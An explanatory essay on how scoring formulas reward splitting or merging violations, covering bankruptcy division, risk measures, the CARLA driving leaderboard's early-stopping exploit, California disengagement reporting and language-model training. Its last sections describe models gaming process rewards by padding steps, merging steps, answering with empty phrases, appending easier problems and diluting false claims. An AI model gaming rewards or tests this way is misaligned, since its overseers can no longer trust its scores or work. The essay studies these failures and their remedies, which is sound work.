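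The second theorem concerns a stronger condition, under which making one violation worse always makes the result worse, unless the other violation has already brought it to complete failure. If there are more than two levels, no operation can meet this condition and also ignore duplicates. Take any level a between the bottom and the top. Under the stronger condition, two violations at level a must give a worse result than one, but an operation that ignores duplicates gives the same result for two as for one. Hard constraints have only two levels, obeyed and broken, so an operation can meet the condition and ignore duplicates.

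For the same reason, a plan judged by its worst violation can break lesser rules without further penalty. If the robot can't avoid a violation at level 0.8, violations below 0.8 no longer affect the comparison between plans, which researchers call the drowning effect. The robot that finds the loading bay flooded may then block fire doors and drop parcels, as long as each of these violations ranks below the wet-floor violation.

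If the level is the length of a violation, scoring only the worst violation also rewards splitting. One visit of 12 seconds scores 12, four visits of three seconds score 3, and twelve visits of one second score 1. Another hundred one-second visits would leave the score at 1. If the level is something else, such as the greatest force in any collision, splitting one contact into several shorter ones improves the score only if it also reduces that force.

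A compromise is a lexicographic ordering, like the one for the broken-down vehicle. In Bistarelli and colleagues' version, the program counts violations at the highest level and moves down a level only if the counts are equal. A plan with one violation at 0.8 then beats a plan with one at 0.8 and two at 0.3. But the first plan loses to one with a hundred violations at 0.7, which many people would find hard to accept.

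This ordering is a weighted sum whose weights rise steeply. The lowest level has weight 1, and each higher level's weight is the weight of the level below multiplied by one more than the number of constraints on that level below. With four constraints at the bottom, two in the middle and one at the top, the weights are 1, 5 and 15. Violating all four bottom constraints gives a penalty of 4, less than the 5 for violating one in the middle. Violating all six lower constraints gives a penalty of 14, less than the 15 for violating the top one.

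The calculation assumes that each constraint fails at most once. If an engineer reuses these weights in a planner that counts failures by time step, four low-ranking constraints could fail on each of 100 steps and add 400 to the total penalty. A middle-ranking constraint with a weight of 5 would no longer outweigh them. It would need a weight of 401, or 801 if the steps were half as long.

### Creditors who merge or split their claims

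Economists have studied splitting and merging in bankruptcy, where creditors' claims add up to more than the firm has. If the rule for dividing the money treats one large claim differently from two small ones, creditors can gain by pooling their claims or by inventing new creditors.

*Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel, 2026) gives an example of dividing 2 among claims of 1, 1 and 2. The constrained equal awards rule gives everybody the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim. The constrained equal losses rule leaves everybody short by the same amount, except that nobody gets less than zero. The proportional rule gives everybody the same fraction of their claim.

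| Rule | Awards for claims of 1, 1 and 2 | The two small creditors together | Their award if they merge into one claim of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Proportional | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal losses | 1/3, 1/3, 4/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The two small creditors gain by merging under equal losses but lose by merging under equal awards, where a creditor with a claim of 2 could raise its award from 1 to 4/3 by posing as two people. Only the proportional rule gives creditors no reason to merge or split.

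The constrained equal awards rule pays each claim up to a cap, and the constrained equal losses rule pays whatever exceeds an allowance. Both formulas have already appeared as penalties, but the incentives are reversed because creditors want large awards and agents want small penalties. Under a cap, creditors can gain by splitting their claims, while agents can gain by merging their breaches.

According to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026), O'Neill introduced the requirement in 1982 that neither merging nor splitting should change the total award. He proved that, together with symmetry, continuity, efficiency and the independence of the result from claimants who claim nothing, it singles out the proportional rule. Later authors found that several of these assumptions were unnecessary. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*,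 have a particularly economical version. It applies if there are at least three potential claimants, each claim is a single number, and the rule covers every way of distributing the same total of claims over any group of claimants. A rule is then the proportional rule if and only if it meets three conditions:

- When two claimants merge, the merged claimant gets exactly what the two got together.
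- The awards add up to the amount available.
- For any given total of claims and amount to divide, at least one claimant's award stays above some floor, or below some ceiling, on some open set of the possible claims.

Any rule that never makes an award negative satisfies the third condition. This condition excludes the strange functions mentioned earlier, so it replaces the assumption that g is increasing. The main argument is the same as for g. The first condition makes awards additive in the claims, and an additive function with a bound of this kind must be linear.

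Ju and colleagues build on a related condition from the economist Hervé Moulin, under which no group can change its total award by moving claims around among its members. Immunity to merging and splitting implies this condition, because a group can make any such move by merging all its claims and then splitting them again. The reverse holds if the rule also gives nothing to people with no claim and awards everyone else the same amount whether or not those people are present.

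Schlegel's theorem covers rules that meet two consistency conditions. First, if any two claimants put their awards together and apply the rule again, they get the same awards back. Second, if the amount available turns out smaller or larger than announced, adjusting the first division gives the same result as starting afresh. Among these rules, only the proportional rule never rewards merging or splitting. The rules that never reward merging form a continuous family from equal awards to proportional division, and those that never reward splitting form another from proportional division to equal losses.

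These theorems apply directly when a regulator divides a fixed sum among offenders. Suppose water companies must jointly pay a levy of £12 million in proportion to their hours of sewage discharge. A company with 30 of the 120 hours pays £3 million, however many subsidiaries it has and however it divides the hours among them, so it gains nothing by splitting or merging. But the price per hour now depends on how long the other companies discharge. If they double their hours, the total rises to 210 and the company pays about £1.7 million for the same 30 hours.

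### Queues, where no fixed order is safe

Proportionality is harder to achieve when the only things to divide are places in a queue. In *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness*, Moulin (2008) considers users who submit jobs of different lengths to a server. If the server takes the shortest jobs first, a user with a four-hour job waits for another user's three-hour job and finishes after seven hours. If the user splits the job into two two-hour jobs, both go first and the work is finished after four hours. If the server takes the longest jobs first, users gain by merging jobs. Moulin shows that every fixed procedure rewards splitting, merging or both.

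His solution is for the server to draw lots for the job that goes last, with probabilities proportional to length, and then repeat the draw among the rest. The four-hour job goes last with probability 4/7, so its expected finishing time is 4 + 3 × 4/7, or about 5.7 hours. If the user splits it in two, one of the halves goes last with probability 2/7 + 2/7 = 4/7, so the expected time to finish both is the same. This works only if users care about the expected wait, whereas a user with a deadline in six hours cares about the whole distribution.

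*On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* studies whether cash payments between users can remove the incentives to merge or split jobs when a server runs the shortest jobs first for efficiency. The server can see how long a job is but not whose it is. The paper proves that no system of payments can prevent both merging and splitting. A designer who has already fixed another part of the system, such as the order of service, may therefore find that no formula is neutral and have to choose whether to allow merging or splitting.

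### Two accounts for two risks

Financial regulators care more about one direction than the other. A futures exchange requires each trader to deposit a margin that covers likely losses. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) propose four conditions that a measure of risk ρ should satisfy. One of them is subadditivity:

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

"Coherent Measures of Risk" argues that if an exchange requires a larger deposit for two risks held together than for the same risks held separately, a trader can open an account for each and deposit less in total. A firm facing such a capital requirement could likewise break itself up into separate companies. In both cases the danger to the exchange or the public stays the same.

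Value at risk, long the standard measure in banking, can fail in this way. At the 95% level, it is the smallest amount that losses exceed with a probability of no more than 5%. Suppose a loan loses 100 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing. Its value at risk is 0, because 4% is under the limit. If one account holds two such independent loans, the probability of at least one loss is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the value at risk is 100. A trader would therefore have to deposit 100 for that account, but nothing if each loan were in a separate account. The 5% works like the allowance for short visits to wet floor, because each piece stays under a threshold that the whole exceeds.

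Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, satisfies the condition. It is 80 for each loan and about 103 for the two together, so holding them in separate accounts would raise the total deposit from about 103 to 160. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its market-risk rules in 2016.

Subadditivity still leaves a reward for merging, which is 57 in this example. Artzner and colleagues can accept that because "a merger does not create extra risk", and two independent loans are less likely to fail together than one loan of twice the size is to fail. Puddles don't offset each other in this way, so a penalty that favours merging visits to wet floor rewards a change that doesn't benefit the building.

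Even in finance the discount can be too large. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* shows that under a subadditive capital requirement, a merger of two firms can increase the shortfall risk, which is the risk of losses beyond the capital held. The merged firm is allowed to hold less capital than the two firms held in total, and this reduction can outweigh the benefit of spreading the risk. The paper therefore proposes a further condition to protect the regulator.

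### Changing the size instead of the number

A linear penalty removes the incentive to rearrange violations only if the optimiser cannot manipulate m. Rounding is enough to restore that incentive. If the program rounds each visit down to whole seconds before adding, a robot that leaves the water every 0.9 seconds has a total of zero. If it rounds up, a visit of 0.1 seconds counts as a full second, so merging visits reduces the penalty. Adding the exact durations first and rounding only the total avoids both problems.

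Nor does the formula help if the agent can make m smaller without doing less harm, for example by hurrying through the water or by combining several secret documents into one file. Both manoeuvres exploit a weakness in the measure of size, which every formula that uses the measure inherits. (Discounting adds another weakness, because it rewards delay.)

Some harms also don't grow in proportion to anything easy to measure. Suppose a robot fetches vaccines from a refrigerator, and the vaccines spoil if the door stays open for ten minutes. One 12-minute opening ruins them all, but six two-minute openings, with time to cool in between, ruin none. A penalty of one point per open minute comes to 12 in both cases, so it gives the robot no reason to close the door between trips. Here a designer should want splitting to reduce the penalty. An allowance of penalty-free minutes for each opening would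 achieve that, provided that the program starts a new allowance only after the refrigerator has cooled. It would be simpler to put a thermometer inside and penalize the time the vaccines spend above their temperature limit.

In other cases the harm depends on the total, so the curve should apply to the total. If water damages a motor slowly at first and then faster, the program can add up all the wet seconds and square the sum. Twelve wet seconds then give a penalty of 144 whether they come from one visit or twelve, so splitting or merging visits doesn't change the penalty, even though the formula isn't linear. This is consistent with the earlier proof, which assumed a separate penalty for each violation.

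The penalty also depends on when the total resets. If it resets with every delivery, 12 wet seconds in one delivery bring a penalty of 144, while six in each of two deliveries bring a total of 72, so the robot gains by spreading its breaches over more deliveries. If the damage to the motor lasts beyond a delivery, the program should carry the total over to the next one and clear it only when somebody replaces the motor.

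## Exploited counts in automated driving

The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software, also resets its penalty, here at the start of each route. Teams submit programs that drive a simulated car along secret routes, and the organisers rank the programs by score. Under version 2.0, which lasted until March 2025, the leading programs could raise their scores by parking the car after a kilometre or two instead of finishing the route.

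### The driving score

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives the driving score for one route as

driving score = R × P,

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes and P is the infraction penalty. (Infraction is the leaderboard's word for a violation.) P starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a coefficient. The coefficient is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle and 0.65 for a static object. Running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle has a coefficient of 0.70, and running a stop sign has 0.80. A car that finishes its route after hitting two vehicles and running one red light therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 25.2. The final score is the average over all routes.

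If the car does nothing for 180 simulated seconds, the simulator ends the route. The car gets no credit for the part it hasn't driven, but standing still is not an infraction, so P doesn't change.

### When stopping early pays

Suppose a car hits one vehicle per kilometre on a ten-kilometre route. After the first kilometre, it scores 10 × 0.6 = 6. The second kilometre doubles route completion, R, and cuts the penalty factor, P, by 40%, so the score rises to 7.2. The tenth kilometre also cuts P by 40% but raises R by only a ninth, so the score falls. The car would score higher by stopping partway than by finishing the route.

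Zimmerlin (2024), in *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, worked out where. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction of it that the car completes, and I the factor by which P shrinks per kilometre, which is 0.6 in the example. After xL kilometres P is I^(xL), so the score is approximately

S(x) = 100 · x · I^(xL).

Its derivative is 100 · I^(xL) · (1 + xL · ln I), which is zero at

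x = −1 / (L · ln I).

If this value is below 1, which happens when I is less than e^(−1/L), the score peaks before the end of the route. The official test routes average 10.295 km, so the threshold is e^(−1/10.295), or 0.907. A car that hits two vehicles per route and does nothing else wrong has an I just below this threshold.

The best stopping distance is −1/ln I kilometres, however long the route is. Zimmerlin applied this to TransFuser++, a neural network that learns to drive by imitating an expert program. Its infractions on practice routes gave I = 0.43 and a best stopping distance of 1.18 km. On an average test route, the formula predicts a score of 4.2 for stopping there and 0.02 for driving to the end.

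The derivation assumes that infractions grow in proportion to distance. Zimmerlin concedes that this isn't strictly true, since infractions come in whole numbers and some stretches are harder than others. The calculation also leaves out penalties for driving too slowly, because they have little effect. (CARLA applies those each time the car completes a quarter of the route, so a car that parks after one kilometre in ten never incurs one.)

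The formula also puts the average number of infractions into the exponent, whereas the leaderboard averages the scores themselves, which a few lucky routes can dominate. When TransFuser++ drove on without stopping, it completed about 70% of practice routes averaging 12.39 km. The formula predicts a score of about 0.05 for that, but the measured score was 0.70. The formula therefore understates the score for driving on, though not by enough to change the advice.

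### Cars halted after one kilometre

Zimmerlin tested the advice on the 20 official practice routes, which are in a simulated area called Town13. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, evaluating each agent three times and adding a version of TransFuser++ trained without data from Town13.

| Test | Halted after 1 km? | Route completed | Average P | Driving score |
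|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | No | 70.1% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Thesis | Yes | 8.0% | 0.59 | 4.81 |
| Paper, trained on all towns | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Paper, trained on all towns | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Paper, no Town13 data in training | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Paper, no Town13 data in training | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Halting multiplied the score by between 3.5 and 7. The halted cars completed about 11% of their routes, or 1.4 km on average, so they may have stopped a little later than the one kilometre stated in the paper. Unlike a robot that merges two visits to a puddle, a halted car does commit fewer infractions, but only because it drives less, and it never delivers its passenger.

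For the 2024 competition, the team set the stopping point at 1.5 km because the secret routes seemed to contain fewer difficult situations than the practice ones. Their entries won one track with a score of 5.6 and came second on the other with 5.2. CarLLaVA won that other track with a score of 6.9 and 18.1% of the route completed, and its developers also acknowledged stopping early.

Zimmerlin and colleagues infer from the low completion rates that all the good entries stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". That may go too far, because a low completion rate doesn't show that a team intended one. The entry Kyber-E2E had a completion rate of only 8.5%, but the leaderboard recorded no case in which it stood still until the simulator ended the route, so its routes must have ended in some other way.

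The organisers accepted the criticism. In its announcement of version 2.1, CARLA wrote that participants had realised the best approach "isn't to attempt completion of the full route", and said such strategies went against the spirit of the leaderboard.

Zimmerlin proposed dividing the number of infractions by the distance driven before applying the coefficients. The score is then roughly 100 · x · I, where x is the fraction of the route completed and I is the infraction penalty, so it rises steadily as the car completes more of the route. With the coefficients scaled down to keep scores in the old range, the car in Zimmerlin's thesis scored 5.02 when it drove on and 0.98 when it halted. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this normalised score for the long Town13 routes and the official score for shorter ones.

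Dividing by distance can inflate the penalty when the distance is small. If a car hits a vehicle after 100 metres and can't continue, it gets the same penalty as a car with ten collisions per kilometre, and P falls to 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006.

### The formula in version 2.1

CARLA chose a different remedy. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the driving score is still R × P, but now

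P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ · nⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type.

| Infraction | Coefficient in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | P after one infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
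| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A single infraction lowers P by almost the same amount under the new formula as under the old one, but repeated infractions lower it far less. After ten vehicle collisions, P is 0.125 under the new formula, compared with 0.006 under the old one.

The formula is a better basis for recomputing a score than the sample output in CARLA's documentation, which shows a P of 0.8 for a route with one red light. That value matches neither version.

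Does stopping early still pay? Suppose infractions add k per kilometre to the sum in the denominator. After d kilometres the score is (100/L) · d/(1 + kd), which rises with d for every value of k. For the car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a ten-kilometre route, the two versions give these scores:

| Car stops after | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
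| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

The result also holds if infractions happen at random at a steady average rate, provided that no coefficient is greater than 1. The coefficient for pedestrians is exactly 1. If a car hits an average of λ pedestrians per kilometre and commits no other infractions, its expected score after d kilometres of an L-kilometre route is 100 · (1 − e^(−λd))/(λL). With one pedestrian hit per kilometre on a ten-kilometre route, the expected score is 6.3 after one kilometre, 9.5 after three and 10.0 after ten. Stopping no longer raises the score, but this car gains only about 0.5 points by driving the last seven kilometres.

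Stopping early can still raise a car's expected score when the danger is concentrated in one place. Suppose a car has driven nine of its ten kilometres without an infraction and sees a crowded junction ahead. If it parks, it scores 90. If it drives on, it scores 100 without a collision and 58.8 with one, so parking gives the higher expected score when the chance of a collision is above 24%. Under version 2.0 the threshold was 25%. The revision removed the incentive to stop early for cars that have frequent accidents, but barely changed it for a good driver facing one hard junction.

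The car could also leave the road, which both versions allow. Distance driven off-road earns no points but isn't penalized. Cutting across 100 metres of grass to avoid the junction would therefore lower the score by about one point on a ten-kilometre route, as long as the car hit nothing and stayed within 30 metres of its assigned path.

### Collecting infractions on one route

Programs also scored higher under multiplied penalties if their infractions were grouped on a few routes, and they still do under the new formula. If two completed routes have one vehicle collision each, both routes score 58.8. If both collisions happen on the same route, the routes score 41.7 and 100, for an average of 70.8. That is a gain of 12 points, compared with 8 under version 2.0. For two infractions with coefficient c, the gain is 100c²/((1 + c)(1 + 2c)) points, which is always positive.

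For programs with many infractions, the revision helped. Suppose a program has 20 vehicle collisions across two completed routes. Under version 2.0, moving from ten on each route to five on one and 15 on the other would have raised its average score from 0.6 to 3.9. Under version 2.1, the same shift raises it from 12.5 to 15.5.

A driving program has little control over where its accidents happen. But if it tracked its own infractions, it would have an incentive to drive less carefully on a route where it had already committed many, because the first vehicle collision on a completed route lowers the score by 41 points and the eleventh lowers it by one.

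### Scores since the revision

The CARLA team advises against comparing scores across the two versions. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* reports scores on the long Town13 routes under the new formula, without early stopping and without Town13 data in training. TransFuser++ scored 4.44, whereas Zimmerlin and colleagues had measured 1.08 for it in the same setting under the old formula. The car completed less of its routes in the newer test, 39% instead of 50%, so the fourfold rise probably comes from the formula and not from better driving.

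The highest score in the 2026 paper was 5.07, for a version of TransFuser++ with an added collision detector. Another version, trained with the detector from the start, completed more of its routes and had fewer collisions per kilometre, but scored only 4.88 because it committed more infractions of other kinds.

Only some researchers have switched to the new formula. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a collection of dangerous test situations, adopted it within months. *BLUE* (2026) still uses the multiplicative formula, both on Longest6 v2, a benchmark whose 36 routes are one to two kilometres long, and on Bench2Drive, whose routes are much shorter. The "driving score" in two CARLA papers can therefore be two different quantities.

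### The same car on short and long routes

The length of an episode can affect the score more than the car's behavior does. Zimmerlin and colleagues cut the long Town13 routes into short ones with a single traffic situation each, such as a left turn through oncoming traffic, and sampled 400 of them. TransFuser++ scored about 85 on these and 1.08 on the uncut routes, which have around a hundred situations each.

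Neither version of the car had trained on Town13, and the situations came from the same routes. The comparison isn't perfect, because the long-route car was a somewhat stronger model and the short test left out the penalty for driving too slowly. Both differences should have favoured the short routes only slightly, if at all, but the gap is a factor of almost 80.

Zimmerlin uses an example to show how route length affects the score. A car hits a vehicle in 20% of situations and commits no other infractions. On single-situation routes, it averages 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. On a route with 93 situations, it has about 19 collisions and scores 100 × 0.6¹⁹, or about 0.006. The new formula narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The short-route average hardly changes, and the long route scores 100/(1 + 19 × 0.7), or about 7.

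Scores can mislead on both short and long routes. A car that crashes in every situation but always continues would score 60 on the short routes, which looks like a pass mark. On the long routes, improving how a car handles a junction near the end may not change its score, because the car never gets that far.

Published results for TransFuser++ include two that differ even more in their conditions:

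| | Bench2Drive | Secret leaderboard routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score, version 2.0 formula | 84.21 | 5.6 |
| Length of a route | About 150 metres | About 10 km |
| Town | All of CARLA's public towns, which the car had seen in training | Town14, which it had never seen |
| Training data | Full dataset | Filtered dataset, about half the size |
| Early stopping | Not needed on such short routes | After 1.5 km |

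Route length probably accounts for much of this difference, and the unfamiliar town may account for some. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, which counts a route only if its driving score is 100. The car with 84.21 points succeeded on 67% of routes.

### Disengagements in California

From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report every year how often their cars dropped out of autonomous mode. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of that mode when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies also reported the cause of each disengagement, who started it, and how many miles each car had driven.

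The first condition is fairly clear, but the second depends on somebody's judgement. Suppose a company's cars drive 10,000 miles and its drivers take over 500 times, 460 times as a precaution and 40 times because they had to. If the company reports every takeover, it has one disengagement per 20 miles. If it reports only the 40, it has one per 250 miles for the same driving.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the wording of the rule is narrower. A company that reported all 500 takeovers and a company that reported 40 could therefore both have cited an official text.

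The count also gave companies a reason to discourage the people supervising experimental cars from taking over as a precaution. A company could also lower its rate by testing on easier roads. A car could leave the count when its permit changed, because companies had to report disengagements only for cars under a testing permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo, which had moved to a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

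### The rule since 2026

California adopted regulations on 28 April 2026 that dropped disengagement reports. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company testing with a driver must file monthly reports of each time the driver takes over in response to a system failure. The regulations define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The reporting requirement begins 120 days after the regulations take effect.

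In the earlier example, the 460 precautionary takeovers would no longer count, and some of the other 40 might not either. If the software works as designed but misjudges a gap in traffic, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The definition also includes cases in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", but it leaves room for disagreement.

The new rule does close one gap by requiring companies to report every such failure, whatever their simulations predict would have happened. For example, a company can't leave a takeover out of its total because a simulation showed that the car would have missed a cyclist.

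California also added other measures with their own counting units. When a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it, the company must report how many minutes it stood there, so readers can tell long blockages from short ones. The company must also report whether several of its cars got stuck at the same time, which distinguishes 50 separate breakdowns from one power cut that stopped 50 cars.

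Hard braking has a threshold instead. A test car's braking counts if it slows the car by at least three metres per second, at a deceleration above five metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Braking in 0.4-second bursts would avoid the count, just as five-second hops avoided the count of puddle visits. Software optimised against this count might learn to brake in a similar way.

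### An exploit or a new definition?

The teams on the CARLA Leaderboard raised their scores without changing the definition of a violation, by parking their cars before the end of a route. They knew that parking did not make the cars drive any better, so the exploit was deliberate, but it was hardly dishonest. Zimmerlin and colleagues explained it publicly, published their code and proposed a formula under which it would stop working. The teams also had little choice if they wanted to compete, since a team that finished every route would have ranked behind worse drivers.

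California's DMV changed the definition, so companies will report smaller numbers even if their driving stays the same. The DMV made the change openly, after several rounds of public comment, and applied it to every company. It explained that routine takeovers revealed little about safety, which the count is meant to track. Companies had asked for the change, and it lowers their numbers. That is a good reason to examine the new definition closely, but it doesn't make the definition wrong.

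A company that had narrowed its reading of the old rule from one year to the next would be harder to judge. Its total would have fallen immediately, whether the company was honestly trying to remove noise or trying to look safer. As with the firm that merged its safety rules, the two years' totals could be compared only if both were counted under the same reading. California's records have a similar break in 2026, and a drop in reported events across that break will not show that the cars improved.

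## Exploited counts in language models

The CARLA teams calculated that parking would raise their scores. Training has produced similar exploits in language models without anyone planning them. Many work because a model can change the number of countable parts in its answer.

### Cutting a solution into steps

A developer can train a language model to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. This reward doesn't show where a solution went wrong. A second model, called a process reward model, provides that information by scoring every step of a written solution, for example with the estimated probability that the step is correct.

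First, a program has to cut the text into steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) cuts it at every blank line. *PDCR* (2026) lists other methods, such as teaching the model to write labels like "Step 1", or cutting where its confidence changes. *PRPO* (2026) argues that labels work poorly with models that haven't learned to write them at every stage. It instead cuts where the model is least certain what to write next, with a minimum distance between cuts.

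A step of reasoning can usually be split into smaller steps, so the mathematics doesn't determine the number of steps. If the program uses blank lines or labels to count them, the model can change the count just by formatting its answer differently.

Wrong steps are also hard to count. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the usual training data marks only the first wrong step, because it can be unclear whether a later step that builds on the error counts as correct.

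### Repeating good steps

If each good step adds to the total reward, the model gains by writing more good steps. A penalty for each bad step instead favors joining bad steps together or writing fewer steps of any kind.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed the first effect in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small model with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of its step scores. The number of steps rose, and the model filled its solutions with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", and eventually with single words and emoji. One such solution earned 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1, it must have had well over a hundred steps.

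The model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 24.90% before training to 11.16% after one pass through the training questions. With a reward for correct answers alone, it reached 30.58%.

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward for a step = min(score − η, 0).

Good steps then earn nothing, and bad ones get a penalty. The second remedy, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score and drops the last step's score. When the program adds these differences, all the scores cancel except the first step's, much as the shopping robot's rewards left only the last level minus the first.

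Delta still gives the model information about later steps, because training credits each step with all the rewards from that point on. Under Delta, this credit is the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer, whatever the model writes in between.

In the example with the total of 146.42, the first five steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, and three meaningless steps near the end score 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The table shows the step rewards for the first five steps alone and with two possible additions, using η = 0.9.

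| Scoring formula | First five steps | Plus ten trivial steps at 0.95 each | Plus the three meaningless steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 4.78 | 14.28 | 5.23 |
| Clip | 0 | 0 | −2.25 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With both remedies, the model reached 31.44% on MATH, less than a point above the result from rewarding correct answers alone. The remedies therefore prevented the damage but did not make the step scores very useful for this model. Gao and colleagues also examined a fixed penalty per step and a correction for length, and found that both could still favour repetition over a correct solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still lists Clip and Delta as protection against repetition.

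Clip could in principle reward a model for merging bad steps. If two bad steps each have a penalty of 0.7, the model could halve the total penalty by writing them as one bad step with a penalty of 0.7.

### Scoring the worst step

Cheng and colleagues compared summing the step scores with using only the lowest one. When they summed the scores, training collapsed after 25 rounds. The model's average over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by round 80.

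They trace the collapse to what the model was writing. In one wrong solution, the first three steps planned the work and the next six carried it out, with errors. The planning steps had high scores and the faulty calculations had low ones, so training made planning more likely and calculating less likely, and the model learned to plan without solving. One of its answers describes seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression, ending with adding up the results, but it never calculates any results to add.

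Under worst-step scoring, a solution's score is that of its worst step, so adding good steps can't raise it. Training with this scoring made all nine steps of the same wrong solution less likely, especially the first incorrect one. Training remained stable for over 200 rounds, and the benchmark average reached 49.3%.

At round 270, however, the model began to exploit the reward in another way, by answering with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that their process reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so it gave these answers high scores even though no solution followed. Taking the minimum of the step scores doesn't help here, because leaving out a step can never lower the minimum.

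Rewarding correct final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems stabilized training and raised the average to 53.3%. Rewarding correct answers on all the problems, without step scores, gave 48.3%. So the step scores helped in this experiment, provided that something else checked whether the model had solved the problem.

In another version, the model put its whole solution into a single step. The cause was the baseline, an average the training program subtracts so that it reinforces only better-than-usual answers. This version subtracted the average step score of the other answers once for every step. Suppose the average is 0.2 and two answers each have a total of 1. An answer with one step keeps 0.8, while an answer with five steps keeps 0. The model therefore stopped writing the blank lines that separated steps, so a long solution counted as one step. Cheng and colleagues removed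 this incentive by calculating the baseline per token (a word or part of a word), so blank lines no longer affected it.

Repetition also returned in a run with doubled step scores. The model began producing long, repetitive solutions that a checking program still accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five rounds. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the reward from solutions that a program flagged as repetitive, but the model then repeated itself in near-synonyms, which the program didn't flag.

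### Dividing by the number of steps

A model can exploit an average by changing the denominator, so averaging may not be safer than summing. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. On one problem, the model used 19 steps at round 80 of training and 39 at round 270, when it spread simple additions over several steps.

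If one of the 19 steps is wrong, 94.7% of them are correct. Splitting the correct steps until there are 39 in total raises that share to 97.4% without fixing the wrong one.

Rahman and colleagues also observed merging, under a reward that divides each step's score by the number of steps. The model put entire solutions inside a single step label. They attribute this to the division, since a single correct step earns 1 and each of ten correct steps earns only 1/10. The division alone can't explain the merging, because the ten steps still earn 1 in total. The method then subtracts the average reward per step once for every step, as in Cheng and colleagues' faulty baseline, and this probably matters more.

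Using only the verdict on the whole solution gave better results than including the share of correct steps, but at first the model exploited it in a different way. The model would attempt the problem, then append an unrelated one that it could solve, and the reward model would approve the solution because of the second problem. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by accepting only solutions with exactly one final answer and nothing after it.

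A small change in the reward formula can reverse its effect on the length of a model's reasoning. *FAPO* (2025), which presents another method for training models to reason, tested a reward for the proportion of correct steps before the first detected error. The model's accuracy improved at first and then stalled, as it learned to skip parts of the reasoning.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that use websites. If each useful-looking action earns a reward, an agent may fill in form fields forever and never submit the form. Rewarding these actions only when the agent completes the task stops this, but an untrained agent never completes the task and so never receives any reward. The guide therefore recommends a softer condition early in training. Safety rewards stay active even when the task fails, because otherwise an agent that was going to fail anyway could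 break soft constraints without losing any reward.

### Diluting false claims

Scores for factual accuracy have the same kind of denominator. FActScore, a widely used example, uses a language model to split an answer into short claims and checks each against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims the source supports, and the rest count as false.

Suppose a model writes a biography containing ten claims, four of them false. If it adds ten obvious truths, such as that the subject is a person, the share of false claims falls from 40% to 20%, even though there are still four of them.

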